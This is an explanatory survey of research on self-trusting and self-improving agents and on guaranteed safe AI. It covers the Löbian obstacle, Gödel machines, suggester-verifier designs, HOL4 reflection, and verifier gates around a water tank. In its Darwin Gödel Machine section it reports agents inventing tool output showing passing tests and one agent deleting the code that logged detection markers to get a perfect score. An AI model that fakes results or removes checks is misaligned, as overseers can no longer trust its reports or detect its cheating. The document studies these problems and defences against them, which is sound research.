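Some obvious ways to give an agent more trust in its successors let it approve anything. One is to use a looser standard than safety, in the hope that any chain of approvals will lead back to a proof of safety. Under this standard, an action is "approved" if it is safe or if T proves that it is approved. The definition guarantees that if an action is provably approved, then it is approved. This is □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem T proves that the action is approved. The proof doesn't depend on what the action does, so it applies equally to a disastrous one.

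Another idea is to reverse the chain, so that T₀ includes the soundness schema for T₁, T₁ includes the schema for T₂, and so on forever. Each agent could then approve the next, and none would have to approve an agent using its own system. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call such a family of systems a waterfall. The definition is circular, since each system refers to the one after it, but Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents an argument by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that such definitions pick out a unique sequence. The simple waterfall still fails, because adding one to every index turns any proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. T₀ can prove this, so it proves that a contradiction in T₀ would give one in T₁. It also proves that T₁ is sound, and therefore that T₀ is consistent, which by Gödel's theorem means that T₀ is inconsistent.

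Fallenstein and Soares show how too much trust can go wrong with an example they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants someone or something to press a button, and doesn't care when. It can press the button now or do nothing, in which case it will face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the goal is met, so it waits. Its later self reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed.

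With the soundness schema for its own system, the agent can turn this reasoning into a formal proof. Without the schema, it can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the Löbian obstacle must not bring the paradox back. They also report that almost the same paradox affects a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities instead of proofs. This is evidence that the difficulty isn't peculiar to formal logic.

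### Two ways round, and what they cost

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions in which the line of successors can continue indefinitely and no agent's system falls below a fixed minimum strength. Weaver calls the constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor".

One repairs the waterfall by attaching a condition to each system's trust in the next. Suppose that we number every possible text, and let T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on all contain Peano arithmetic. The extra axioms of T₅ say:

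if text number 5 is not a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then whatever T₆ proves is true.

ZF is a standard system of set theory, much stronger than Peano arithmetic. An agent using T₅ can check that text number 5 isn't a proof of a contradiction in ZF, and then rely on T₆. A successor using T₆ does the same with text number 6. The argument against the simple waterfall doesn't work here, because it needs all the conditions to hold at once. That would mean ZF is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove.

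The drawback is that, if ZF is consistent, every agent in the line has a false belief. Working in T₀, suppose that no text is a proof of a contradiction in ZF. Then every condition holds, and the earlier argument applies and yields a contradiction. So T₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent. The systems in the sequence are consistent, but some of what they prove is false.

An untrue theorem about set theory can matter for safety, because an agent that acts on proofs could act on it. Suppose the agent considers the plan "start a search for a contradiction in ZF, and press the button when the search succeeds". It can prove that the search will succeed, so it can prove that the plan meets its goal. If ZF is consistent, the search runs forever and the button stays unpressed.

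In the other construction, called parametric polymorphism, every agent uses the same system. The system has a symbol κ for a whole number that its axioms don't specify. The axioms do include the rule that if κ is greater than 0, then whatever the system proves is true when κ − 1 replaces κ. The agents prove that an action is safe for the next κ steps, instead of forever. Suppose the successor starts one step from now and proves that its own action is safe for κ steps. The parent can conclude only that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. But since one step will already have passed, this is enough to show safety for κ steps from now.

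Löb's theorem doesn't apply because each use of trust lowers κ by one, so the system never infers a statement from the fact that it proved that same statement. We can also show, from outside the system, that it is consistent. If κ is 0, the new axioms require nothing, so they are trivially true. If all the axioms are true when κ is some number *n*, then everything the system proves is true for κ = *n*, which is what the new axioms require when κ is *n* + 1. So κ could be any whole number, and people who follow this argument can conclude that the agents will be safe for as many steps as they like.

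An agent inside the system can't draw that conclusion. It can't prove that κ is a million, or even greater than 0. It is also hard to say what κ stands for, or what it would mean for a real agent to believe in a number of remaining steps that it knows nothing about.

### Later attempts

Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes a way to avoid the untrue theorems in the conditional waterfall. At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Fallenstein and Christiano constructed an endless sequence of systems that prove only true statements, with each system proving that the next is consistent. Consistency is a weaker property than soundness, so an agent gets a weaker assurance about its successor's proofs.

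Fallenstein and Soares showed that each system in the sequence can prove the soundness of the next for statements of the form "at every time, such-and-such holds", as long as a computation can check what happens up to any given time. Their example is "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world", for every ℓ. Many safety requirements have this form. "Someone will press the button eventually" does not, because it is true if the press happens at any time at all, so no fixed amount of waiting can refute it. This limited trust therefore doesn't support the procrastinating agent's argument. This trust does cover a goal with a deadline, such as pressing the button within an hour.

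Logic limits how far anyone can relax this restriction. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) begins from a theorem about 2-consistency, a property stronger than consistency and weaker than full soundness. No program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong, 2-consistent systems in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. The theorem also rules out such a list if the systems prove only true statements and each proves the full soundness schema for the next. A designer who wants an endless line of successors therefore has to either allow systems that prove false statements or weaken what some systems prove about their successors' soundness.

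Weaver proposed changing what counts as permission to act. His systems have an extra symbol for "assertible", which roughly means that a sentence has a perfect justification. They can infer "A is assertible" from A, but they have no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". Such a system can prove that everything it proves is assertible without the problem Löb's theorem creates. An agent that may act on "A is assertible" as well as on A can use its assistant's reports without rechecking them, and can also act on "either A is true or A is provable".

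When the second agent acts for itself, Weaver needs something closer to κ. He introduces an endless series of unspecified numbers, each greater than the next. Each agent's number sets how many layers of assertibility ("it is assertible that it is assertible that …") it accepts between its proof and its goal. The parent accepts one more layer than its successor, which is enough for it to approve the successor. Weaver suggests thinking of the parent's number as very large. He admits that the system is nonstandard, and doubts that the problem has any standard solution when posed this way.

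*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* argues that the obstacle also affects the usual logics of knowledge and belief, which most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on. An agent using one of these logics runs into a contradiction once it can form sentences about its own beliefs. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid this contradiction.

### What the obstacle means for building AI

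The Löbian obstacle arises when someone writes down the most straightforward formal account of an agent that has good reason to trust its successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff took this as a sign that nobody yet understood such trust well enough, and they describe their own constructions as only a partial answer. They do not claim that the obstacle will prevent anyone from building AI, including AI that modifies itself. A developer can build a system that rewrites itself without proving anything, and people plan for their future selves without proving that their reasoning is sound.

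A natural objection is that the parent requires too much. It could approve any successor whose code contains the same rule, "take no action without a proof in T", without proving that the successor's actions will meet the goal. The parent can confirm that the rule is there by reading the code, as in line 1 of the argument. The parent's designers already trust T, so they would be satisfied with such a successor.

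This works for exact copies, and for successors that differ only in how they search for proofs. But the parent would have to reject every successor with a different rule, even a better one, and could never improve its own logic. Fallenstein and Soares expect that a self-improving system might eventually want a very different architecture, such as one spread over many computers with no single part acting as the agent. To judge such a design, the parent has to ask what it will do to the world, which is the question that led to line 3. Still, the objection shows that the Löbian obstacle matters less to designers who are willing to fix the approval rule permanently.

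Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended their model to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows. For uncertain environments they had only a version they call very crude, and they left open the problem of finding a basic decision rule for self-modifying agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to such agents. It develops tiling for agents that maximize expected utility instead of demanding proofs.

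Weaver also suggests a simpler way to keep the proofs, which is to let the second agent think but not act. It would search for proofs and hand them to the first agent, which would decide what to do with them. The first agent would then need to approve only the proofs it receives, rather than all of the second agent's future judgments at once. For an AI that modifies itself, this could mean forbidding it to rewrite certain parts of its own code. Designs that split an agent into a powerful searcher and a fixed checker divide the work in the same way.

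## A small checker inside a powerful agent: the Gödel machine and the suggester-verifier design

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the Gödel machine in *Gödel Machines* (2003). It can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. Later researchers returned to a fixed checker, partly because this freedom causes difficulties.

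### How a Gödel machine decides to rewrite itself

The machine starts with two programs that share one computer. One program interacts with the outside world and can be any existing learning method, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the rewards and costs, and whatever its designers know about the environment. Utility is usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

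The proof searcher writes candidate replacement programs. For each one, it tries to prove what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem, which has this form for some moment *t* in the near future:

*u*(the machine at time *t* with the switch on) > *u*(the machine at time *t* with the switch off)

Here *u* is expected utility. "On" means the machine hands control to the replacement at time *t*. "Off" means it keeps running as it is and looking for other replacements. If the machine completes the proof in time, it turns the switch on, and the replacement may then overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

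Checking a proof takes almost no work. The machine can lengthen a proof only through a few built-in instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying an inference rule to two earlier lines, so it can't add an invalid step. It only has to confirm that the last line has the form of a target theorem.

Some target theorems are easy to prove. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that could earn the highest possible reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, but whose initial program begins with a long set-up phase. Suppose each press earns 1 point, no step can earn more, and 100 steps remain. A replacement program that only presses the lever will earn 100 points. If the machine spends even one more step on setting up, it can earn at most 99. It can therefore prove that switching is better without working out exactly what it would earn by carrying on.

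Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem shows that, if the axioms are consistent, the machine can accept the first improvement it finds without missing a larger gain by not waiting. The utility of leaving the switch off already includes the value of any better replacement that the machine would find by waiting, so if waiting were the better choice, the machine could not prove the target theorem.

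"Optimal" here means optimal only relative to the given axioms, utility function and search method, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. A participant in *AI reflection problem*, an online discussion, asked whether the search might run forever, since even the first rewrite has to be better than everything the machine would find by waiting.

The search could also be extremely slow. It divides its running time among all possible proof-writing programs, giving longer ones smaller shares. If the programming language has 10 instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one step in every 10^20. Schmidhuber proves that the search takes at most a constant factor longer than the best such program would take alone, but in this example the constant is about 10^20. The machine could replace its search method with a faster one, but it would first have to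 use the slow method to find a proof that justifies the change.

### Can the machine trust its later selves?

Schmidhuber addresses a common question about the Gödel machine, which is what prevents later rewrites from being destructive. The machine makes its first rewrite only after proving that the rewrite is useful, taking into account all the later rewrites it leads to, so one proof covers every later generation.

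This correctly describes what a target theorem would establish, but Fallenstein and Soares doubted that the machine could prove one in the cases that matter. If the replacement is another Gödel machine with the same axioms, then to show that it will do well, the present machine has to show that the replacement's own rewrites will be good because each will come with a proof. That requires the present machine to assume that whatever its own axioms prove is true, which runs into the Löbian obstacle. It could choose a replacement with weaker axioms, but Fallenstein and Soares considered this undesirable.

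They found a second difficulty in the comparison with leaving the switch off. If the machine leaves the switch off, it will keep acting on proofs in its present system, which it can't prove consistent. In an inconsistent system every statement has a proof, so the searcher might "prove" that the best possible policy is worth adopting, and adopt it. The machine can't rule out this possibility, so it can't prove that a rewrite is strictly better than leaving the switch off. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes consistency, but the machine can't use that assumption in its own proofs.

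The lever example avoids both difficulties because the replacement doesn't act on proofs, and the limit of 99 points holds for every policy the old program might adopt, however it came to adopt it. A faster proof searcher is a harder case, although Schmidhuber suggests that the benefit of doubling the speed of one of its subroutines may be easy to prove. The new searcher might find the same rewrites sooner, but that helps only if those rewrites are good.

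The 2006 version of Schmidhuber's paper predates this objection. In it, Schmidhuber responds to a more general worry about statements that no proof can settle by saying that the machine will ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove. This protects the machine from bad rewrites, but if the objection is right, the machine may also ignore most of the good ones.

### The suggester and the verifier

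Another participant in *AI reflection problem* asked why the whole machine needed to be able to change. They proposed a fixed program, M, that searches for proofs and controls a second program, O, that acts in the world. M replaces O whenever it proves that another program would do better, but it never modifies itself. O could still become a self-modifying program, so the design would keep most of the possible gains in speed. The participant noted one remaining danger, that O might accidentally destroy the hardware M runs on.

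Fallenstein and Soares studied a similar division in their 2014 paper. Their agent has a fallback policy, which gives a default action for every observation, and a suggester, which is intelligent but which nobody fully trusts. The suggester may propose a different action, *a*, along with a formal proof that

EU(*a*) ≥ EU(fallback action)

where EU is expected utility given what the agent has just observed. A simple verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action *a*. If it isn't, or if the suggester offers nothing, the agent takes the fallback action.

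Suppose the agent trades grain, its fallback is to buy nothing, and its utility is its profit. The suggester proposes buying 100 sacks at 5 euros each for a customer who has agreed to pay 6. If the definition of EU includes this contract, the suggester can prove that the expected profit is 100 euros, which is more than the zero profit from buying nothing, so the agent buys the grain. Now suppose the suggester proposes buying 100 sacks based on a forecast that prices will rise. If nothing in the definition of EU implies a rise, the suggester can't prove that buying is better than the fallback, so the agent buys nothing.

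The agent needs only a definition of EU that proofs can refer to, and never has to evaluate EU. This definition contains both the world model and the goal.

Fallenstein and Soares connect the design to a phrase by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted an AI to be "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The suggester is meant to make the agent beneficial, while the verifier and a cautious fallback, such as doing nothing, are meant to keep it from being destructive.

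For a single purchase, the verifier only has to check the proof it is given. A rewrite is harder to justify because the new agent will make its own choices later. Suppose the old agent's fallback is worth 0.5. After the rewrite, the new agent will make one of two equally likely observations, and its fallback will be worth 0.4 after one and 0.8 after the other. If the new agent never does worse than its fallback, the rewrite is worth at least (0.4 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.6, which is more than 0.5, so the old agent should approve it.

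The Löbian obstacle arises at the last condition, because the new agent departs from its fallback whenever it has a suitable proof. If both agents use the same system, the old agent can prove that such proofs are trustworthy only if it can also prove that *every* possible action is at least as good as the new fallback, which would make the fallback the worst choice or tied for worst.

### The procrastination paradox

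Adding this trust as an axiom brings back the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off pressing a button forever. In the suggester-verifier design, the agent's fallback is to press the button now, which is worth 1, and waiting is worth whatever its next choice is worth. The suggester proposes waiting and offers this proof:

1. At the next step, the agent will either press the button or act on a proof that its choice is worth at least 1.
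2. If it presses the button, the result is worth 1.
3. If it acts on a proof that its choice is worth at least 1, then its choice is worth at least 1. (This is the added axiom.)
4. So waiting is worth at least 1, which is as much as pressing the button now.

The verifier finds no invalid step in this proof, however many times the suggester offers it. The rule for valuing delay doesn't reveal the mistake either. If the agent always waits, the rule reduces to "waiting is worth as much as waiting", which is true whatever value we assign to waiting.

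The agent in this story fails because it has the wrong axiom. Its verifier has no bugs, and its suggester isn't trying to deceive anyone.

Fallenstein and Soares's more limited trust, which covers only claims of the form "at every time, such-and-such holds", can work in this design. They put their target theorem into that form by adding up utility step by step and giving later steps less weight. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, everything after the tenth step counts for only 1/1,024 of the total. If an action is worse than the fallback, a finite calculation can show it, because the steps beyond some point carry too little weight to make up the difference.

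Delay also lowers the score under such a goal. Suppose each step earns 1 point from the step at which someone presses the button onward. With these weights, pressing it now is worth 1 and pressing it one step later is worth 1/2.

### Reflection in HOL4

These results were all on paper. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented part of the reasoning in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL). They wanted HOL4 to prove statements of the form "if HOL proves φ, then φ", which logicians call a reflection principle. HOL can't prove all such statements about itself, so they added an assumption.

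The assumption is that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size larger than the set of whole numbers. We cannot reach it from smaller sets, either by taking all the subsets of one or by combining fewer than that many of them. The assumption goes beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and set theorists often study it.

The proof keeps two copies of the logic apart. Outer HOL is the logic in which the user works, and inner HOL is a mathematical description of the same logic within it. The large cardinal provides a model of inner HOL, which is a collection of objects that its sentences can be about. The argument then has four steps:

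1. Suppose inner HOL proves φ.
2. Whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model, so φ is true in this one. (Kumar and other collaborators had already proved this general fact.)
3. For φ to be true in this model means the same as φ in outer HOL.
4. So φ holds in outer HOL.

Most of the new work went into step 3. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote about 1,800 lines of code that generate a proof of this match for almost any statement a user supplies. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) adds that Kumar's earlier work assumed a model of set theory inside HOL, whereas his paper with Fallenstein derives one from a simpler axiom.

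The method also works for false statements. In a simple example, "Safe *t* *v*" means that *v* is not equal to *t* + 1. This holds for every whole number *t* when *v* is 0, but fails at *t* = 0 when *v* is 1. For either value of *v*, HOL4 can prove that if inner HOL proves "Safe *t* *v* for every *t*", then that statement is true. By Löb's theorem, no consistent system can prove this about its own proofs of a false statement. Outer HOL can prove it about inner HOL because only outer HOL has the extra assumption.

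Inner HOL therefore also can't use the assumption to trust a further copy of itself. Fallenstein and Kumar show why this matters with the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. The designers need the reflection principle only once if every new version must keep the same replacement mechanism. But if new versions may change the mechanism, each version must be able to trust the proofs that justify the next.

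Model polymorphism, a technique from Fallenstein and Soares's 2015 report on Vingean reflection, makes this possible. Let "Safe *t* *v*" now mean that version *v*, and any later versions it permits, will behave safely for *t* updates. The current system installs *v* only if it receives a proof in HOL that, for every *t*,

if there are *t* strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last, then Safe *t* *v*.

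HOL4 can prove that if such a proof exists, then for every *t*, Safe *t* *v* holds given *t* + 1 of these cardinals. Suppose the designers want the original system to be safe for three updates, and assume three such cardinals exist. After the first update, the new version has to be safe for only two more, which the theorem guarantees because two updates require 2 + 1 = 3 cardinals. The new version's own proof can use the same theorem about its successors, with one fewer update and one fewer cardinal.

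The proofs cover every value of *t*, so no version has a built-in limit on how many updates it can approve. This resembles the use of κ in parametric polymorphism. To conclude that the system is safe for any number of updates, people outside it must assume that there are arbitrarily many of these cardinals. Fallenstein and Kumar note that a much stronger assumption from set theory, the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, is enough to build a model in which this holds.

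They demonstrated software that proves these reflection theorems, and left a working self-replacing system for later. The charity Open Philanthropy collected one outside review and two internal ones in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The outside reviewer knew of no earlier system that could support such reasoning to any depth in a general-purpose logic, but noted that the paper had no case study and apparently no program written within HOL that could check HOL proofs, which a self-replacing operating system would need.

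The internal reviewers doubted the work would matter for AI safety, because they expected AI systems to reason mostly by heuristics. One reviewer suggested easier solutions for an AI that did rely on proofs. Its designers could add enough axioms to cover a fixed number of generations, or let it improve only certain components, as long as those components kept some fairly weak properties.

A weaker requirement already works in practice. Milawa, a theorem prover that Fallenstein and Kumar describe, lets users replace its entire proof checker once they prove that the old checker could have proved everything the new one will accept. The new checker may be faster or accept shorter proofs, but it can't establish anything new. Milawa therefore doesn't need to prove that its own theorems are true. Fallenstein and Kumar wanted to explore a version of HOL that would require only a proof that the new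 checker is sound, so that the new checker could prove theorems the old one couldn't.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber argued that if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, "then humans cannot do much either". But programmers regularly improve software without proving that their changes help. They test a change and keep it if the results are good.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a self-improving system that works this way. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, whether another tool helps a coding agent depends on the task and on how the underlying language model was trained, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another.

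The system starts with a coding agent, made up of a language model and code that gives it tools and instructions. The language model never changes. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favoring agents that have scored well and have few descendants. That agent studies the records of its test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system tests the modified agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

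Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, and for 80 rounds on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. They also tested the best agent from each run on the other benchmark.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Best agent from this benchmark's run | Best agent from the other run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% | 24.5% |
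| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% | 28.9% |

The agent that developed on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one that developed on Polyglot, so its improvements were useful beyond the tasks used to select them. The improvements from Polyglot helped much less on SWE-bench.

Some useful changes came through agents that scored worse than their parents. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent includes two such drops, and a system that kept only immediate improvements would have abandoned it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents can't change the procedure that selects and tests them, so in this respect it is closer to the divided designs than to Schmidhuber's original, in which every part could change. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) also uses a form of evolution to develop self-improving coding agents. The Airlock of October 2026 does require formal proofs, but for an agent's tool calls.

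Benchmark tests can miss a harmful change that a proof about the right property would rule out. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmarks leave out properties such as safety, self-improvement could make an agent more misaligned with each generation. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and found no harmful or malicious behavior.

They did find unreliable and evasive behavior. When the language model's input included a long record of earlier work, it sometimes wrote fake output from a testing tool it had not run, including a report that all the tests had passed. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, adds in its own account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, that the agent later took these fake logs as evidence that its changes worked. Sakana AI counts this as the system hacking its reward function, while the paper treats it as hallucination.

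Zhang and colleagues then used the system to try to fix the problem. They had the code insert markers whenever the agent actually called a tool. If markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool's output. Agents could score up to 2 points for avoiding this and using real tools. They had instructions not to change the markers.

In a run of 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 by making real improvements. Another reached the perfect score of 2 after only two modifications in its lineage, because it had deleted the code that logged the markers. The model could still invent tool results, but the scoring program could no longer detect them. The researchers found the deletion by reading the record of code changes. They had already hidden the scoring program from the agents, because agents cheated this way more often when they could see it.

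Requiring a proof might not have stopped this change. The agent without markers did get a higher score. If that score had been a Gödel machine's utility function, "this rewrite raises utility" would have been true, and the machine might have been able to prove it.

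## Guaranteed safe AI: holding outputs until their safety is proved

A proof that a rewrite will raise a test score is only as useful as the score itself. Researchers working on guaranteed safe AI instead want proofs about a system's effects on the world, such as a proof that it will keep a power grid stable. They also keep the checker separate from the AI system whose outputs it checks. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) grouped several existing proposals under the name "guaranteed safe AI" and gave them a common definition.

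Proponents of guaranteed safe AI compare powerful AI with aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, which have to meet strict safety standards. Testing can reveal dangers in an AI system, but it can't show that none remain. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

### Three components and a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model has to include every future effect of the system that matters to the specification. The specification has to express how much risk society will tolerate, ideally after public deliberation. The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. It includes the checker and may also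 include tools that search for a proof.

An appendix to "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines the approach mathematically. A policy π takes everything the system has observed and done so far and assigns a probability to each possible next action. The specification ψ gives each combination of a policy and a world model a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a tank never overflows. The verifier calculates this value or finds bounds on it. If the requirement is a probability of at least 0.999, and the verifier shows that the true value lies between 0.9995 and 1, the system meets the requirement.

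The world model has to allow for uncertainty. Sometimes its builders know the odds, as with a part that fails once in 10,000 hours. When they know only the range of possibilities, as is often the case with human behavior, the model can list everything a person might do without giving odds, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for each possibility.

Some specifications need a definition of harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues offer one as a starting point. An event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than a default level and some alternative would have left them better off. Suppose a drug pump's dose leaves a patient at 0.5 on a scale of well-being, where the default is 0.7. The pump has caused harm if another dose would have left the patient at 0.8, but not if the patient would have been at 0.5 whatever the pump did.

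### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Each of the three components has its own scale, so level 3 in one column of the table does not correspond to level 3 in another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
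| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges relies on intuition | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models that people can test against their own | Rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Test templates with randomly chosen details |
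| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | Logical formulas that rely on neural networks to recognize some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None needed; the specification covers all possible worlds | Formal rules that AI assembles from parts people have audited | The same search, using the system's internal states as well |
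| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

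Only verifiers at levels 8, 9 and 10 give what Dalrymple and colleagues consider strong guarantees. A verifier can reach level 9 either by formally proving that the system never fails or by establishing that the probability of failure is at most, say, one in a million. At level 8, the verifier may still be searching for failures, as long as it can calculate how much of the system's possible behavior it has yet to cover. The definition of guaranteed safe AI also includes weaker guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computation.

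At the highest level for world models, no world model is needed. A proof that a chess program makes only legal moves comes close, because it depends on nothing outside the program. Proofs about physical harm nearly always need a world model. A strong verifier can't make up for a weak model, because a level 10 verifier working from a level 1 world model proves theorems about a simulator that nobody understands.

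### What people need to understand

Dalrymple and colleagues claim that their approach doesn't depend on how developers made the AI system. If the verifier can establish that the system or its output meets the specification, the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the system. Similarly, the kernel's check in proof-carrying code doesn't depend on who wrote the packet filter or how.

The guarantee doesn't require anyone to understand the system, but in practice an opaque system can make a proof much harder to find, because the prover has to establish facts about everything the system might do. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the alternative of extracting a readable policy from the system and proving things about that directly. They suspect this would often be harder than writing a good world model. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy for playing chess well.

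They also claim that people don't need to understand the proof, only the program of a few hundred lines that can check it. This is why they consider a formal proof at level 9 enough, even if it is far too long for anyone to read. The claim is correct for Pollack's first question, whether the proof is valid. To answer his second, what the proof shows, people still have to understand the specification and the world model.

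### A water tank at the gate

Dalrymple and colleagues' examples range from translating computer code to stabilizing the climate. All of them are too large to work through by hand, but an example about a water tank is small enough.

The world model is one line. Every minute, a controller pumps in enough water to raise the level by *u* centimeters, where *u* is anything from 0 to 6. Over the same minute, people draw off enough to lower it by *d* centimeters. If the level is now *x*, then:

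next level = *x* + *u* − *d*, where 1 ≤ *d* ≤ 4.

The model includes no probabilities for *d*, so a proof has to cover every value from 1 to 4. The specification requires every reading of the level to be between 20 and 80.

The proposed policy is a neural network that reads the level and the price of electricity and tries to pump when power is cheap. Its developers need a certificate that it will keep the level within bounds. The level is within bounds at the start, so it is enough to prove that whenever one reading is within bounds, the next will be too. The level comes out lowest when people draw 4 and highest when they draw 1, so the proof must establish two inequalities for every level from 20 to 80 and every price:

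- *x* + *u* − 4 ≥ 20, or *u* ≥ 24 − *x*
- *x* + *u* − 1 ≤ 80, or *u* ≤ 81 − *x*

Between 24 and 75, any amount of pumping satisfies both, so the network's choices matter only near the limits. At a level of 22 it must add at least 2, and at 78 it must add no more than 3. The prover can divide these two zones into small intervals and work out the most and the least that the network could add in each. The checker verifies these calculations, so nobody has to predict how much the network will pump on a particular afternoon.

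Suppose that at a level of 78, when power is very cheap, the network would add 5. If people draw only 1, the level will reach 82, so no valid certificate exists and the gate stays closed. The developers can use this case to retrain the network. Once a retrained network has a certificate that passes the check, the gate can release it.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest releasing a system for a limited time, after which it must pass the verifier again or shut down safely. One reason is that the world model may be wrong. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε per step, a policy that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps will stay safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is 1 in 10,000 per minute, this lower bound is 99.4 percent for an hour and 86.6 percent for a day. Renewing the release every hour gives the operators a regular chance to compare the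 model with recent readings, though it doesn't remove the risk.

A run-time monitor can make this comparison continuously. If the level is 50 centimeters, the network adds 2 and the next reading is 45, then 7 centimeters of water have left the tank, perhaps through a burst pipe. The model allows no more than 4, so the proof no longer applies and the monitor hands control to a backup controller.

The backup needs its own guarantee, based on weaker assumptions. If it only pumped harder, it could add at most 6 a minute while the tank lost 7. If it closes the inlet and outlet valves instead, the water level will stay the same as long as the valves hold, but the users will have no water. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise propose that a self-driving car's backup should meet a smaller set of safety rules under weaker assumptions about the road.

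The monitor can react only after something has gone wrong. If the level had been 22 when the pipe burst, the network could have added 2 and the level would still have fallen to 17, below the limit, before the monitor could detect a problem.

### One action, one policy or a whole system

The tank's certificate covered everything the network might do. A gate can instead check each action when the network proposes it. If the level is 50 and the network proposes adding 6, the next level will be between 52 and 55, so the gate allows the action. If the level is 78 and the network proposes adding 5, the gate blocks the action and a backup rule takes over. The backup rule adds 4 when the level is below 50 and 1 otherwise, which keeps any level that starts between 20 and 80 within those bounds. This method works however unreliable the network is, and it requires no proof about the network itself.

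The gate has to check whether the system can stay safe beyond the next reading. A car doing 100 kilometers an hour, 20 meters from a wall, hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer brake in time. In the design described in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the verifier must certify before each action that a backup controller will very probably still be able to bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the verifier can't certify this in time, the backup takes over.

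One proof can then cover the whole system, even though the network inside it has no certificate. Suppose the backup can keep the system safe now. If the verifier approves the network's next action, the backup will still be able to keep the system safe after that action. If the verifier doesn't approve it, the backup takes over at once. The same argument applies at each later step, so the proof covers any number of steps. If the backup works only with high probability, the proof must also include the small risks that add up from step to step.

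A certificate for a whole policy has to cover every situation in the model, but there can be weeks to find it because the check happens before release. A certificate for one action covers much less but has to reach the gate within seconds or minutes. Dalrymple and colleagues' mathematical definition concerns whole policies, but they also say the verifier must approve "any output", which they call a core feature. They accept checks before release and during operation.

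An output can also be a policy, such as a program an AI system writes to run the water tank. The program is a single output, but certifying it requires a proof that covers the tank's behavior for as long as the program runs it.

### Neural certificates

The tank has one changing quantity that matters for safety, and we could find its certificate by hand. A power grid has thousands, and we may be unable to construct a step-by-step proof about a neural network that controls a grid. In the May 2026 thesis *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann considers neural certificates a promising alternative. A neural certificate is a mathematical function that a neural network learns through training and whose existence implies the desired property.

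The standard hand-made version is a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from where it should settle. Suppose a controller adds 6 centimeters of water when the tank's level is below 50 and nothing otherwise, and let

V(*x*) = the distance between *x* and 50.

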